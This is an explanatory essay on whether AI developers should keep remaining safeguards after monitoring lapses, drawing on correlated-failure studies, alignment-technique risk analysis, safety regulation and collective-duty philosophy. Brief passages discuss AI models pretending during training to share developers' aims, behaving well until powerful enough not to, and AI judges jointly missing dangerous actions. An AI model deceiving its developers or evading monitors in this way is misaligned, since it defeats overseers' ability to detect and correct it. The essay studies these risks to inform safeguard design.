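Averages can also hide differences between kinds of harm. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) describes an illustrative model of an AI system that searches a company's files. In the model, access rules on individual documents stop 98 per cent of attempts to retrieve files the user isn't allowed to see, and the other safeguards stop none. If the access rules lapse, the others are worth nothing against this harm, however well they deal with other harms. A developer should therefore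 apply the rule to each kind of harm separately and add up the results.

### Safeguards that lapse together

Whatever ended the monitoring may also have damaged the remaining safeguards. Suppose a budget cut ends the monitoring and removes so many vetting staff that 60 per cent of attempts now get past the access controls. With independent staging, the access controls prevent 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2, half what their old record suggests. The developer should find out why one safeguard lapsed before relying on another.

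Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one event disables several protections. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission considers such failures a significant reason that safety systems at nuclear plants become unavailable. Its best-known example is the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, and it also cites a 1985 incident at the Davis-Besse plant, which lost both its main and auxiliary supplies of feedwater. More copies of a protection don't help much if one event can disable them all.

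Separate ownership doesn't guarantee independence either. Ghanem points out that two organisations can have different managers and budgets and still share blind spots because they license the same AI model. A developer that buys monitoring from one company and customer screening from another could have this problem without knowing it. Ghanem recommends measuring how often two checks fail together and comparing that with the product of their separate failure rates. In the example with skilled and clumsy attempts, the ratio is 0.04 to 0.02, or 2. The ratio can also be below 1 if each check is good at catching what the other misses.

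### Twenty-seven programs for the same job

The best-known test of independence involved computer programs. Engineers had proposed making critical software more reliable by having several teams write the same program separately, running all the versions and taking the majority answer. If the versions failed independently, two would rarely be wrong at once.

Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Nine students at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program for a simple anti-missile system. The program had to decide whether to launch an interceptor based on simulated radar data. The students all worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass 200 test cases before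 Knight and Leveson accepted it.

They then ran all 27 programs on a million random cases and compared the answers with those of another program they had checked extensively. They estimated that this was equivalent to about twenty years of real use. The programs were individually very reliable. Six never failed, and even the worst was right more than 99 per cent of the time.

But two or more programs failed together in 1,255 cases. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, this would have happened in about 126 cases. In two cases, eight programs failed at once.

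About half of the faults involved more than one program. Four students assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was the same as comparing the angles, which is true in exact mathematics but not with a computer's rounding. More than one student forgot one of the ways in which three points can lie on a straight line. Using students from two universities didn't prevent shared faults, since every one in Knight and Leveson's preliminary analysis appeared at both. Some parts of the problem were probably harder than others, and the students gave surprisingly similar answers when asked what they had found difficult.

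Critics objected that the students had used poor methods and that better ones would have removed most of the shared faults. Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, answered that a group led by NASA had since collected the same kind of data from 20 other programs and reached the same conclusion. They also said they had never claimed that using several versions was useless. Their result showed only that the versions of one fairly small program didn't fail independently.

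Using several versions helped a good deal. The average program failed in 0.0007 of cases, while the average group of three, taking the majority answer, failed in 0.00004, about a seventeenth as often. If the versions had failed independently, the figure would have been roughly 0.000001. The multiplication rule was therefore far too optimistic, but rejecting the extra versions because they weren't independent would have given up most of the available improvement.

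Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI systems in place of students. They used five coding tools, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 programs passed the first 200 tests. In a million further cases, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if they had failed independently.

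Many of the AI programs made the same geometry mistake. They had to find the smallest circle containing three points, but they found the circle passing through all three, which is sometimes larger. Changing the language or the tool didn't reliably prevent shared mistakes, but the average number of failures per million still fell from 387 for one program to 131 for a group of three that voted. Much of the gain came from outvoting a few bad programs, the worst of which failed more than 10,000 times. Voting couldn't help when two of the three made the same mistake.

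Both experiments give anyone deciding whether to keep a safeguard reason to check the multiplication rule before using it. They are weaker evidence about how much protection would remain if a safeguard lapsed, because neither involved removing a safeguard from a working package. The test cases were also random, whereas people trying to misuse an AI model may look for its weak points.

### Ten techniques that may fail together

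Similar doubts apply to the methods developers use to make AI models safe in the first place. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, compare one technique that fails with probability 0.01 to ten techniques that each fail with probability 0.1. If the ten are independent, the probability that all ten fail is 0.0000000001. If they always fail together, it is 0.1, so the single technique is better.

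Even a little overlap makes a large difference. Engineers often assume that a fixed share of each safeguard's failures comes from a cause that disables all the others too. If that share is 10 per cent, the probability that all ten techniques fail together is just over 0.01, so they are no safer than the single technique. Three of them would do almost as well as ten, so losing one would matter very little as long as several others stayed.

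The independent figure would also be hard to confirm by experiment, because joint failures would happen only once in ten billion trials on average. Butler and Finelli similarly argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify assuming independence for aircraft software and other programs that must almost never fail.

Dung and Mai examined seven alignment techniques and seven conditions that could make them fail, to find out which techniques might fail together. One condition is that models learn early in training to pretend that they share their developers' aims. Another is that judging an answer is about as hard as producing it.

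Three of the cheaper techniques shared nearly all their weaknesses. One trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, another uses an AI system's ratings, and the third trains a capable model on the judgments of a weaker one. All three depend on a person or an AI system being able to recognise a good answer. Debate and representation engineering shared only one of the seven weaknesses, which was that a model might behave well in training and dangerously in new situations. In debate, AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge. In representation engineering, researchers look for concepts such as honesty inside a model and adjust them.

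Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and for one of the seven techniques their table and discussion are inconsistent about whether deception is a danger. The table lists the conditions in which each technique might fail, but not how often two fail at once. Two techniques could both be vulnerable to deception and still catch different deceptive models. The analysis therefore gives good reason to doubt that the techniques are independent, but it doesn't provide the probabilities needed to apply the keep-or-drop rule.

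More direct evidence is starting to appear on safeguards for AI systems that act for their users. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, found that pairs of AI judges missed the same dangerous actions much more often than multiplying their individual miss rates would predict. When one judge was combined with a set of fixed rules, the rate of shared misses was close to the prediction.

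### Choosing a backup

Dung and Mai conclude that researchers should often prefer a technique that fails in different conditions from the others, even if it fails more often. That advice is good while the other safeguards are working but can be bad when one of them may lapse.

Suppose the monitoring misses 10 per cent of attempts and the developer can add only one more safeguard. A second monitor run by another company would miss exactly the same attempts, so the miss rate would stay at 10 per cent. A crude filter that misses half of all attempts, but fails independently of the monitoring, would reduce it to 5 per cent.

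| Extra safeguard | Harm gets through while the monitoring works | Harm gets through after a lapse |
|---|---|---|
| Second monitor | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Crude filter | 0.05 | 0.5 |

While the original monitoring works, the second monitor adds nothing and the crude filter halves the risk. If the original monitoring lapses, the second monitor leaves a fifth as much risk as the filter would. If the two cost the same, the filter is the better choice only if the original monitoring has at least an 89 per cent chance of lasting. A developer that seriously doubts its monitoring will last should usually choose the safeguard that works best alone, even if it looks redundant today.

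## Can keeping a remaining safeguard make things worse?

The keep-or-drop rule allows for a safeguard that does harm once another has lapsed, but the examples so far have mostly assumed that such a safeguard exists. Surgery does harm if nobody will stitch the wound afterwards, but few safety measures are so plainly dangerous. People who argue for dropping a remaining safeguard usually have less direct harms in mind. Keeping it may delay a failure until the stakes are higher, let another company do less, encourage people to take risks, or make the other safeguards work less well.

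### Failing later and harder

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024), in *AI Safety*, imagine a climber who is four feet off the ground and certain to fall. She asks you for chalk, which would improve her grip for a while but wouldn't prevent the fall. With the chalk she will fall from higher up and may die, so you shouldn't give it to her. They argue that some AI safety work is like the chalk. Their argument has four premises:

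- **Certain Failure:** a safety failure will occur. (They suggest counting only events directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.)
- **Getting Worse:** the more powerful you expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse you expect the world to be.
- **Comparison:** you expect AI to be more powerful at its first failure if you provide the safety measure than if you don't.
- **Common Decency:** if you expect an act to make things go worse, you shouldn't do it.

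It follows that you shouldn't provide the safety measure. The argument only requires later failures to be worse on average. It still holds if spikes and pillows at the foot of the cliff make some high falls less damaging than some low ones.

The argument doesn't apply to many safeguards. Sterilising surgical instruments doesn't make them more dangerous over time, and locking your door doesn't make burglars more powerful. The developer's vetting might be more like a climber's chalk, which can let the climber get higher before falling. If vetting keeps out the clumsier criminals after the monitoring has stopped, the developer may spend a year improving the model and signing up thousands of customers before the first serious misuse.

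The argument applies less well to staged release. A developer that limits its release to a few dozen organisations also limits the harm a failure could do, so the Comparison premise looks false. The premise could still be true of a developer that keeps admitting new groups on schedule because it has noticed nothing wrong. The argument also loses its force once a failure would already be catastrophic, because failing sooner would then be no better.

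Cappelen and colleagues consider three replies, including that of optimists, who reject Certain Failure. To do so, optimists have to argue that safety will improve faster than the danger grows. Arguing that safety measures make disasters rarer isn't enough, because a longer wait also makes the next disaster worse. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that safety will improve fast enough, because every safety measure depends on fallible people and devices, and because safety gets harder to improve as it nears perfection, while doing damage takes no precision. Even if AI's ability to protect people matched its ability to harm them on average, its ability to harm would sometimes be greater.

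Mitigators reject Getting Worse and propose putting a net under the climber. Cappelen and colleagues answer that nets can fail too, and that softening a failure may also change when it happens. More uncertainty about the date can raise the average damage even if the average date stays the same. Suppose the damage is the square of the number of years before the failure. A failure certain to come in year five does 25 units of damage, while an even chance of failure in year three or year seven does 29 on average.

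They concede that some measures both help prevent a fall and soften it. Handles fixed to the rock make climbing safer and give a falling climber something to grab, so she may be better off climbing higher with them. Monitoring is this kind of safeguard because it can stop an attempt at misuse or cut short one that has begun to succeed.

Holists consider later failures as well as the first. Suppose a terrorist plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000 and then a city of 400,000, and you can save only the village. You should obviously save it, even though the first successful attack will then be bigger. Cappelen and colleagues classify Holism as a challenge to Comparison, but this example does not challenge Comparison. It shows that Getting Worse can be false, because the outcome with the bigger first attack is better. They reply that AI disasters may not be fixed in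 advance like these attacks, since an early one might make people better prepared for the next.

### If the monitoring comes back in time

Keeping the vetting can make things worse if it only delays misuse. Suppose there is no monitoring, and the first serious misuse will come in spring and do 100 units of harm if the developer drops its vetting. If the developer keeps the vetting, the misuse will come in autumn, still with no monitoring, and do 300 units of harm because the model will have more customers by then. A delay is more valuable if the developer can use it to restore the monitoring.

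Now suppose the developer restores the monitoring over the summer. If the monitoring would prevent nine in ten such failures, the expected loss from keeping the vetting is only 30, and Certain Failure is the false premise. If it couldn't prevent the misuse but would stop it early and limit the damage to 30, failure is still certain, and the false premise is Getting Worse. Comparison can still be true in both cases, since any failure still comes later.

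A slim chance of restoring the monitoring doesn't justify keeping the vetting. If the probability of restoring it in time is *s*, the expected loss with vetting is 300 − 270*s*, which is below 100 only if *s* is above about 0.74. A developer that keeps its vetting while it tries to restore the monitoring should therefore have a credible date for doing so.

The developer could also withdraw the model, which would be like asking the climber to come down. When the abstract by Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne appeared on an online forum, one commenter objected that they had overlooked pausing, the main measure some safety advocates want. Another asked whether the argument assumes its conclusion. That criticism is too hasty, but the argument does depend heavily on Certain Failure, which a developer that can still withdraw its model has no reason to accept.

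### Accidents as warnings

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne similarly argue in *AI Survival Stories* that small accidents may frighten the public into supporting a ban on dangerous AI research, so preventing them could make a catastrophe more likely. Sterri and Skjelbred, in *Automation and Its Discontents*, doubt that it is permissible to make serious accidents much more likely for the sake of a ban that may never come or may prove unnecessary. They also doubt that this would work, because companies could dismiss a small accident as a technical glitch, a very large one might come too late, and the most dangerous systems might behave well until they were powerful enough that they no longer had to.

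Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne reply that they want people to make political use of accidents that happen, and don't support causing accidents or standing by while they occur. That answers much of the ethical objection, but it also means their proposal gives a developer no reason to drop its vetting, since the developer can still learn from whatever gets past it.

People don't always learn from disasters, either. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* points out that COVID-19 caused between 15 and 35 million extra deaths but did not lead to an adequate effort to prevent the next pandemic. NASA did better after a fire killed the crew of Apollo 1, because its engineers could work out exactly what had gone wrong, according to *Will there be warning shots?* from If Anyone Builds It. A developer without monitoring would struggle to do the same, and might not even notice a small early failure.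 The case for letting one happen is therefore weakest when monitoring has lapsed.

### When a rule for one company lets another do less

A safeguard can also do harm because someone else relies on it. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, study this with a mathematical model of two companies. A generalist builds a general-purpose AI system, and a specialist adapts it for a particular use, such as summarising doctors' notes. A regulator first announces the minimum level of safety that one or both must reach. The generalist then decides how much to invest in safety and performance, the specialist adds to what it receives, and the two share the revenue. If either pulls out, both get nothing.

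In the simplest example, two companies split the revenue equally, and each unit of safety in the finished product adds 1 to that revenue. A company that adds *x* units of safety pays *x*². (Performance works the same way and doesn't affect the result here.) Without any rule, each company maximises *x*/2 − *x*² by choosing *x* = 0.25, so the finished product has a safety level of 0.5.

Suppose the regulator now requires the specialist's product to reach a safety level of 0.4, which it already exceeds. The generalist knows that the specialist will have to reach 0.4 even without its help, so it stops investing in safety. It then earns 0.2 from safety, compared with 0.1875 if it keeps contributing. The specialist does just enough to comply, and the product ends up less safe than it was without the rule. The same happens with any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5.

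| Minimum safety required | Generalist adds | Specialist adds | Total safety | Generalist earns | Specialist earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| 0.4 from the specialist | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| 0.3 from the generalist | 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.185 | 0.2125 |
| 0.3 from the generalist, 0.6 from the specialist | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.21 | 0.21 |

The two rules in the last row make the product safer and both companies richer. Without them, the companies might agree to invest more, but the specialist moves last and would profit by breaking the agreement. The generalist would expect this and break it first. With rules for both, each company can invest knowing that the other must too.

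Laufer and colleagues prove that, when costs take this general form, at least one weak rule for the specialist alone will backfire if each company would have invested in both safety and performance without it. In their simulations, letting the companies bargain over the revenue didn't prevent this. A rule for the generalist alone never backfires.

In the model, keeping a remaining safeguard can reduce safety. Suppose a package requires a safety level of at least 0.3 from the generalist and at least 0.4 from the specialist's finished product, which then reaches 0.55. If the regulator can no longer enforce the generalist's minimum, safety falls to 0.4. Dropping the specialist's minimum too would raise it to 0.5, but the regulator could do better still by raising that minimum to 0.6. The specialist would then lose money on safety but earn enough from performance to stay in business.

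In Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, Laufer compares the generalist to a food supplier that relaxes its own checks because restaurants must inspect every ingredient. He adds that the model doesn't measure the effect of any existing law. Its main results also assume only one specialist, and competition between several might change them. In the running example, the developer's customer vetting could make things worse through this mechanism if another company does less because of it. A cloud provider, for instance, might skip its own identity checks. If nobody is relying on the vetting, this mechanism gives the developer no reason to stop.

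### People who feel protected

In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that seat belts encourage reckless driving, because drivers who wear them have less to fear from a crash. Economists call this offsetting behaviour or risk compensation. His research assistant estimated how many people would have died on the roads without the belts and found no evidence that the rules had done any good, according to Chicago Booth's *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*. Peltzman concluded that more deaths among people outside the cars had offset the lives saved inside them (Robertson, 1977, *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*).

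A seat belt doesn't protect people outside the car, so they can be worse off even when drivers are safer. If a belt halves the chance that a crash kills the driver, drivers' overall risk of death rises only if they crash more than twice as often. But the risk to pedestrians rises if drivers crash even slightly more often.

Later researchers mostly found less offsetting behaviour than Peltzman had. *Critique of Sam Peltzman's Study* reconstructed his equations for deaths over time and found them too unstable to use for predictions. *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour* (Crandall and Graham, 1984) found some offsetting behaviour, but the direct benefit of the safety devices appeared to be much larger. *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior* (Garbacz, 1985) applied Peltzman's basic model to richer data and found little or no offsetting. According to the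 blog post *Peltzman Effect*, Alma Cohen and Liran Einav's study of seat-belt laws found no evidence of it.

Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006) report, however, that most tests of car safety policies had found some offsetting behaviour, but that these tests used aggregate data, which makes it hard to tell whether the drivers with safer cars were the ones who became less careful. Some drivers probably offset part of the protection by driving less carefully, but the evidence that they offset all of it is weak.

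Only a very large reaction to the developer's vetting would cancel its benefit. In the earlier example, the vetting stops four in five attempts at misuse, so people would have to react in ways that made misuse five times as common, or five times as damaging, before the developer would do better without it.

The car studies also differ from a lapse because the drivers did have the seat belts they relied on. A customer who thinks somebody is monitoring the system, and so lets the AI model handle its payroll, is relying on a safeguard that no longer exists. That mistake could do much more damage than ordinary risk compensation, but the remedy may be to correct it and keep the vetting.

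### More guards and less security

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, experts urged the US government to post more guards at nuclear facilities. Scott Sagan warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that extra guards could make a facility less secure, for three reasons. An added guard may secretly be working with the attackers, which is an example of what Sagan calls common-mode error. Guards may also shirk because they expect their colleagues to do the work. And the people running a facility may take more risks if they feel better protected, which he calls overcompensation.

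Sagan illustrated shirking with invented numbers. A single guard has a 75 per cent chance of stopping an attack, and each guard added reduces everyone's individual chance by 15 percentage points. The nuclear security researcher Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, changed one assumption. In his version each new guard reduces everyone's chance by 15 per cent of what it was, so it never reaches zero. If any one guard can stop the attack and their chances are independent, the results are:

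| Guards | Sagan's assumption | Bunn's assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% |

Under Sagan's assumption, adding a third guard slightly reduces security, and six guards are useless. Under Bunn's, security declines only slightly after the fifth guard. If each added guard reduced the others' effectiveness by only 5 per cent, security would soon approach 100 per cent. Bunn finds his own assumption more plausible because many facilities around the world employ large numbers of guards. He also notes that nobody had published data on how strong these effects were.

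Interviews with guards and other sources provided some evidence of related problems, suggesting that some US nuclear plants had responded to demands for more security by overworking their guards, lowering hiring standards and holding down pay. But adding guards can also make each one more effective. Guards at some plants said they would probably run from a terrorist attack because they expected to be hopelessly outgunned, and a larger force might persuade them to stay. With more guards, a plant could also staff its most critical posts in pairs. One traitor would be a serious problem in a force of five guards facing three attackers, but probably not in a force of twenty.

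In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan (2008) simulated a simple security system and found support for two of Sagan's three hypotheses, including common-mode error. A simulation can show that a mechanism is possible, but not how strong it is at a real facility.

A developer's remaining safeguards can also create new risks. For example, vetting may require the developer to store copies of thousands of passports, which thieves could steal. Vetting carries that risk whether or not the monitoring is running, so the lapse in monitoring alone doesn't make the risk a stronger reason to stop vetting.

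Shirking should usually become less of a problem after a lapse, because there are fewer colleagues to rely on. Suppose a facility with three guards loses one. On Sagan's figures, the other two have an 84 per cent chance of stopping an attack if they know he has gone and adjust. If nobody tells them, each keeps working as if there were three, and the chance is only about 70 per cent. Sending a second guard home would make the chance 75 per cent, which is better than keeping two guards who don't know about the loss but worse than keeping both and telling them.

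### What to show before dropping a safeguard

Bunn notes that Sagan gave a warning but didn't recommend fewer guards. Three questions Bunn would settle before changing the size of a guard force also apply to the developer's vetting. Does it help in ways the argument for dropping it ignores? Do its harms outweigh its benefits at the developer's current level of protection? Could it matter against a larger threat even if it adds little against the usual one? For example, vetting that rarely catches an ordinary fraudster might still stop an organised group.

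The developer should also compare dropping the vetting with repairing the package. In the two-company model, abolishing the remaining rule was better than keeping it unchanged, but making it stricter was better still. The developer should also ask whether dropping the vetting would undo the harm. If customers have grown used to trusting the model with their payroll, they may keep doing so after the vetting ends, with less protection.

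Some of this can be tested. US nuclear facilities hold exercises in which mock attackers with laser weapons try to defeat the guards, and Bunn suggests using them to learn how the number of guards affects performance. He wants independent teams to design these exercises, because guards are unlikely to seriously consider that they might be shirking. A developer could similarly pay outsiders to pose as criminals and try to pass its vetting. Independence matters here too, because a developer that finds a safeguard harmful can drop it and save money. *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) complains that AI developers already choose which risks to consider, set the thresholds and judge whether their own safeguards are sufficient.

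### Would it help to disclose the lapse?

Disclosure works best when the harm comes from a false belief. If staging does harm only because customers assume it means somebody is checking, a clear notice that nobody is could make staging worth keeping. Telling the vetting staff that nobody will check after them may help just as much, as it did with the two guards.

Telling people the facts doesn't help when they already know them and still have a reason to behave badly. In the two-company model, the generalist stops investing in safety because it knows what the specialist must do. Drivers already know they are wearing seat belts. A customer who knows about the lapse may accept the risk because somebody else will suffer most of the harm.

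A notice that monitoring has ended doesn't prevent a delayed failure either, unless it leads someone to restore the monitoring, limit the release or withdraw the model. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) suggests that the most serious failure in AI safety may be the loss of people's ability to detect, contest and correct errors. A developer that announces it has stopped monitoring is being honest about losing some of that ability, but it still can't see what its customers are doing.

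Disclosure can also do harm by alerting criminals that nobody is watching. The developer can reduce this danger by giving its regulator and vetting staff the full details immediately and telling customers only what they need to decide what to entrust to the model. If it can't warn customers without inviting attacks that the remaining safeguards won't stop, it should suspend access before the announcement.

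## Who is bound when different parties hold different parts?

A developer often can't keep up a safety package alone. Suppose customers use its model through a cloud company. To monitor them, the cloud company has to pass on records of what they do, and the developer has to employ people to read those records. Neither part protects anyone without the other, and thieves may steal records that nobody reads. If each company expects the other to stop, each has a good reason to stop as well, and then it is hard to say which one has failed in its duty.

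### Two doctors go golfing

In Estlund's medical version of this problem, a patient will die unless Dr Slice operates on him and Dr Patch stitches the wound. His death would be painless without surgery, but agonising if Slice operated and Patch didn't stitch the wound. Both doctors go golfing, and each would have gone whatever the other did.

Most people feel that the doctors have wronged the patient. But Slice was right not to cut, because nobody was going to stitch, and Patch was right not to stitch, because there was no wound. Estlund points out that three claims can't all be true:

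- **Moral failure:** it is morally wrong if the doctors leave the patient to die.
- **No wrong without obligation:** if something is morally wrong, some agent had an obligation to act differently.
- **No violating agent:** nobody in this case had an obligation to act differently.

Estlund gives up the claim that every wrong involves somebody's broken obligation. He proposes that there can be a plural requirement, which is a moral requirement on a combination of acts by several agents that is no single agent's duty. It is a plural requirement that Slice cuts and Patch stitches if:

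1. Patch has an obligation to stitch if Slice cuts;
2. Slice has an obligation to cut if Patch stitches;
3. it ought to be the case that Slice cuts and Patch stitches.

The two conditional duties wouldn't be enough on their own. If your neighbour starts lifting one end of a piano, perhaps you ought to take the other end, but the piano may be fine where it is. The last clause adds that the operation ought to happen. Estlund doesn't define this "ought" beyond saying it is neither an agent's obligation nor another plural requirement. That is a serious gap, because this clause has to explain the feeling that the doctors did something wrong.

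The case resembles Estlund's Build and Comply, except that different parties hold the two parts. A plural requirement on the two companies would mean that the developer must read the records if the cloud company sends them, and that the cloud company must send them if the developer has people ready to read them. While both have stopped, neither has a duty to restart alone, but something is still morally wrong.

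The political philosopher Zofia Stemplowska doubts that the doctors were able to save the patient. She compares them to two strangers in separate rooms, each with a thousand numbered buttons. They can save a person's life only by pressing the same number, but they can't communicate. Nobody would say that they ought to have saved that person. Estlund (2020), in *Replies to critics*, answers that neither stranger knows which button to press, while each doctor knows what her part is and how to do it. A musician who knows her half of a duet is still able to play it when her partner stays at home.

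Two companies can be in either position. If they have agreed on what the records should contain, each can do its part without further discussion. If the cloud company has to guess which of many formats the developer's software can read, the two companies are more like the strangers with the buttons, and it isn't fair to blame either one for the missing monitoring until somebody settles the format.

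### Could the duty belong to both of them?

Mellor and Shea, in *What Are We to Do?*, think that Slice and Patch together ought to operate, although neither ought to do her part alone, just as Kim and Paul can together outweigh Mark even if neither does so alone. They don't mean that the doctors form an organisation with a mind of its own. What people ought to do depends on their options, and a pair can have options that neither person has alone. Cutting and stitching is the best of the doctors' four combinations, but for Slice alone, cutting is the worst option because Patch would still be on the golf course.

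In another of Mellor and Shea's cases, each person ought to act but the two together ought not to. Amy and Brad's grandmother lives in a nursing home that rarely allows visits. It will allow them next Saturday, but both grandchildren have booked a spa day for then, and each knows that the other has. Each ought to visit, since otherwise nobody will. But their grandmother has dementia and becomes upset and confused if more than one relative comes on the same day. She would be worse off if both came than if neither did, so it is false that they ought both to visit.

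If somebody rang Amy and Brad separately and truthfully told each that they should go, they might produce the worst outcome by both obeying. Companies could cause the same problem with stopgaps. After the monitoring stops, it might help if either the developer or the cloud company made every customer choose a new password, but if both did it on the same afternoon, they might lock out thousands of people. A regulator that writes to both companies should say which one should act.

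Boylan (2023), in *Putting oughts together*, defends a principle that seems to conflict with this. If two things each morally ought to happen, and it is consistent for both to happen, then they ought to happen together. Amy and Brad can both visit, so their case meets the consistency condition. But the disagreement may be smaller than it looks. On one of Mellor and Shea's two analyses, "Amy ought to visit" assumes that Brad won't, and "Brad ought to visit" assumes that Amy won't. We can't simply combine the two judgments, because they rest on different assumptions.

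By the test Björnsson gives in *On individual and shared obligations*, people share a duty if acting would be morally important and they would act if they all cared as much as morality can demand. Suppose some teenagers chase a cat up a tree, and it takes two people to put up a ladder. If the others refuse to help, one willing teenager has no individual duty to get the cat down, because she can't do it alone. But she may still share an obligation with them, which she wouldn't if she were there by herself. By the same test, Slice and Patch, who are both golfing, share an obligation to operate, because they would operate if they both cared properly about the patient.

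Björnsson can therefore blame the teenagers who refused without blaming the one who would have helped. He defines caring as a disposition to notice what matters for something and to spend resources on it, so the idea also fits companies reasonably well. A developer cared too little in this sense if it never asked why the records had stopped.

### Thinking as a group, and saying so

Some philosophers think people can have duties about how they reason. In *Team reasoning and collective moral obligation*, Blomberg and Petersson discuss Agnetha and Benny, who reach a burning building from opposite sides and cannot talk to each other. One room has one child in it and another has two, and they can save the children in a room only if they both go there. They obviously ought to save the two. But if each asks only "What should I do?", the answer is to go wherever the other is going, which doesn't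 tell either of them which room to choose. They can solve this by both asking "What should we do?" and then each doing their part.

Blomberg and Petersson think Agnetha and Benny share the obligation as long as they can reason in this way. Anne Schwenkenbecher adds that each must have an individual duty to do so. Stephanie Collins thinks that they have such duties if they both want to save more children, but that two people who aren't an organised group can't have a duty together.

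Reasoning as a group solves Agnetha and Benny's problem because each can expect the other to reason the same way. Slice can also work out that "we" ought to operate. But if she then does her part while Patch is golfing, the patient dies in agony, so she has to find out first whether Patch is willing to take part.

According to *Excused by the unwillingness of others?* (2012), other people's refusal to do their part of a joint task excuses you from yours if you would have done it had they been willing. People who are all unwilling therefore can't excuse one another. The doctors Slice and Patch fail this test because each would have played golf even if the other had been willing to help. A doctor who cancelled her golf and played only after her colleague refused to help would pass.

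Slice seems to have broken a duty to be ready to cut if Patch would stitch, though the test doesn't mean that she should have cut anyway. If she did break that duty, the claim that there is no violating agent is false. But this can't be the whole answer, because the patient also dies if both doctors are willing but each has good reason to think that the other isn't.

A duty to say that you are willing to do your part would cover that case. If Slice calls Patch and says "I'll cut if you'll stitch", Patch can save the patient by agreeing. If she refuses, she is to blame. Estlund doubts that any account built on individual duties can explain every case. He may be right about whole societies, in which nobody can call everyone, but two companies that do business together can hardly claim that they were unable to talk to each other.

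### When protection needs both firms

Suppose two firms, A and B, each maintain one safeguard at a cost of 2. The safeguards work only together, and are then worth 6 to each firm. If both firms maintain theirs, each gets 6 − 2 = 4. If only one does, it loses 2. A firm that lets its safeguard lapse gets 0 whatever the other does. The table lists firm A's result first.

| | Firm B keeps | Firm B lapses |
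|---|---|---|
| **Firm A keeps** | 4, 4 | −2, 0 |
| **Firm A lapses** | 0, −2 | 0, 0 |

A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices in which nobody could do better by changing only their own choice. There are two here without any randomness: both firms keep, or both lapse. If firm B will keep with probability p, firm A can expect 6p − 2 from keeping and 0 from lapsing, so it gains by keeping only if p is above 1/3. (There is a further equilibrium in which each firm keeps with probability exactly 1/3, but a little more or less confidence would push them away from it.)

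Assuming that the other firm is equally likely to make either choice, when a firm has no information about it, creates two problems. At even odds, keeping is worth 1 on average, so both firms would keep. But Blomberg and Petersson point out that if each knows the other is reasoning this way, each should be almost certain of what the other will do, which contradicts the even odds. The rule can also discourage cooperation. In one version of the Stag Hunt game, hunting a hare gives you 2 whatever the other hunter does, while hunting a stag gives you 3 if the other hunter joins you and 0 if not. At even odds the hare is worth 2 and the stag only 1.5, so both hunters choose the hare.

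### When each safeguard helps alone

Now suppose each safeguard is worth 3 to each firm, whether or not the other safeguard is in place. If only one firm keeps its safeguard, that firm gets 3 − 2 = 1, and the other firm gets the full 3 without keeping its own.

| | Firm B keeps | Firm B lapses |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A keeps** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **Firm A lapses** | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |

Each firm is now better off by 1 if it keeps its safeguard, whatever the other does, so the only equilibrium is for both to keep theirs. The two tables have the same payoffs when both firms keep their safeguards, so here too a good record with the full package doesn't show what either safeguard is worth alone.

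If each safeguard cost 4 instead of 2, it would become an advantage for protection to require both. Where each safeguard helps alone, a firm would lose 1 by keeping its own, whatever the other firm did. Both firms would let their safeguards lapse and get 0, although each would have got 2 if both had kept them. Where protection requires both safeguards, neither firm could benefit from the other's without keeping its own. It would still be an equilibrium for both to keep their safeguards and get 2 each, though each firm would have to be more than two-thirds sure that the other would keep its safeguard.

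The economist Jack Hirshleifer compared such cases in *From Weakest-Link to Best-Shot* (1983). He imagined a low, round island where each citizen builds a dyke along her own stretch of coast. The sea comes in over the lowest dyke, so everyone's protection depends on its height. He called this a weakest-link case. Our first table is a simple example, while the second shows an additive case, in which the firms' contributions add up. Hirshleifer argued that people neglect weakest-link protection less than additive protection, because anyone who skimps on it also loses some of her own protection.

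Howard Kunreuther and Geoffrey Heal studied a mixture of the two in *Interdependent Security* (2003). An airline can screen the bags that its own passengers check in, but a bomb may still arrive in a bag from another airline. Suppose that a bomb would cost an airline 1,000, that it can suffer this loss only once, and that screening costs 85. An airline that doesn't screen has a 10 per cent chance of letting a bomb onto its own plane. If the other airline doesn't screen, there is a 30 per cent chance that a bomb arrives from there. (These made-up probabilities are far too high for real airlines.)

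| | Other airline screens | Other airline doesn't screen |
|---|---|---|
| **Expected cost of screening** | 85 | 85 + 300 = 385 |
| **Expected cost of not screening** | 100 | 100 + 0.9 × 300 = 370 |

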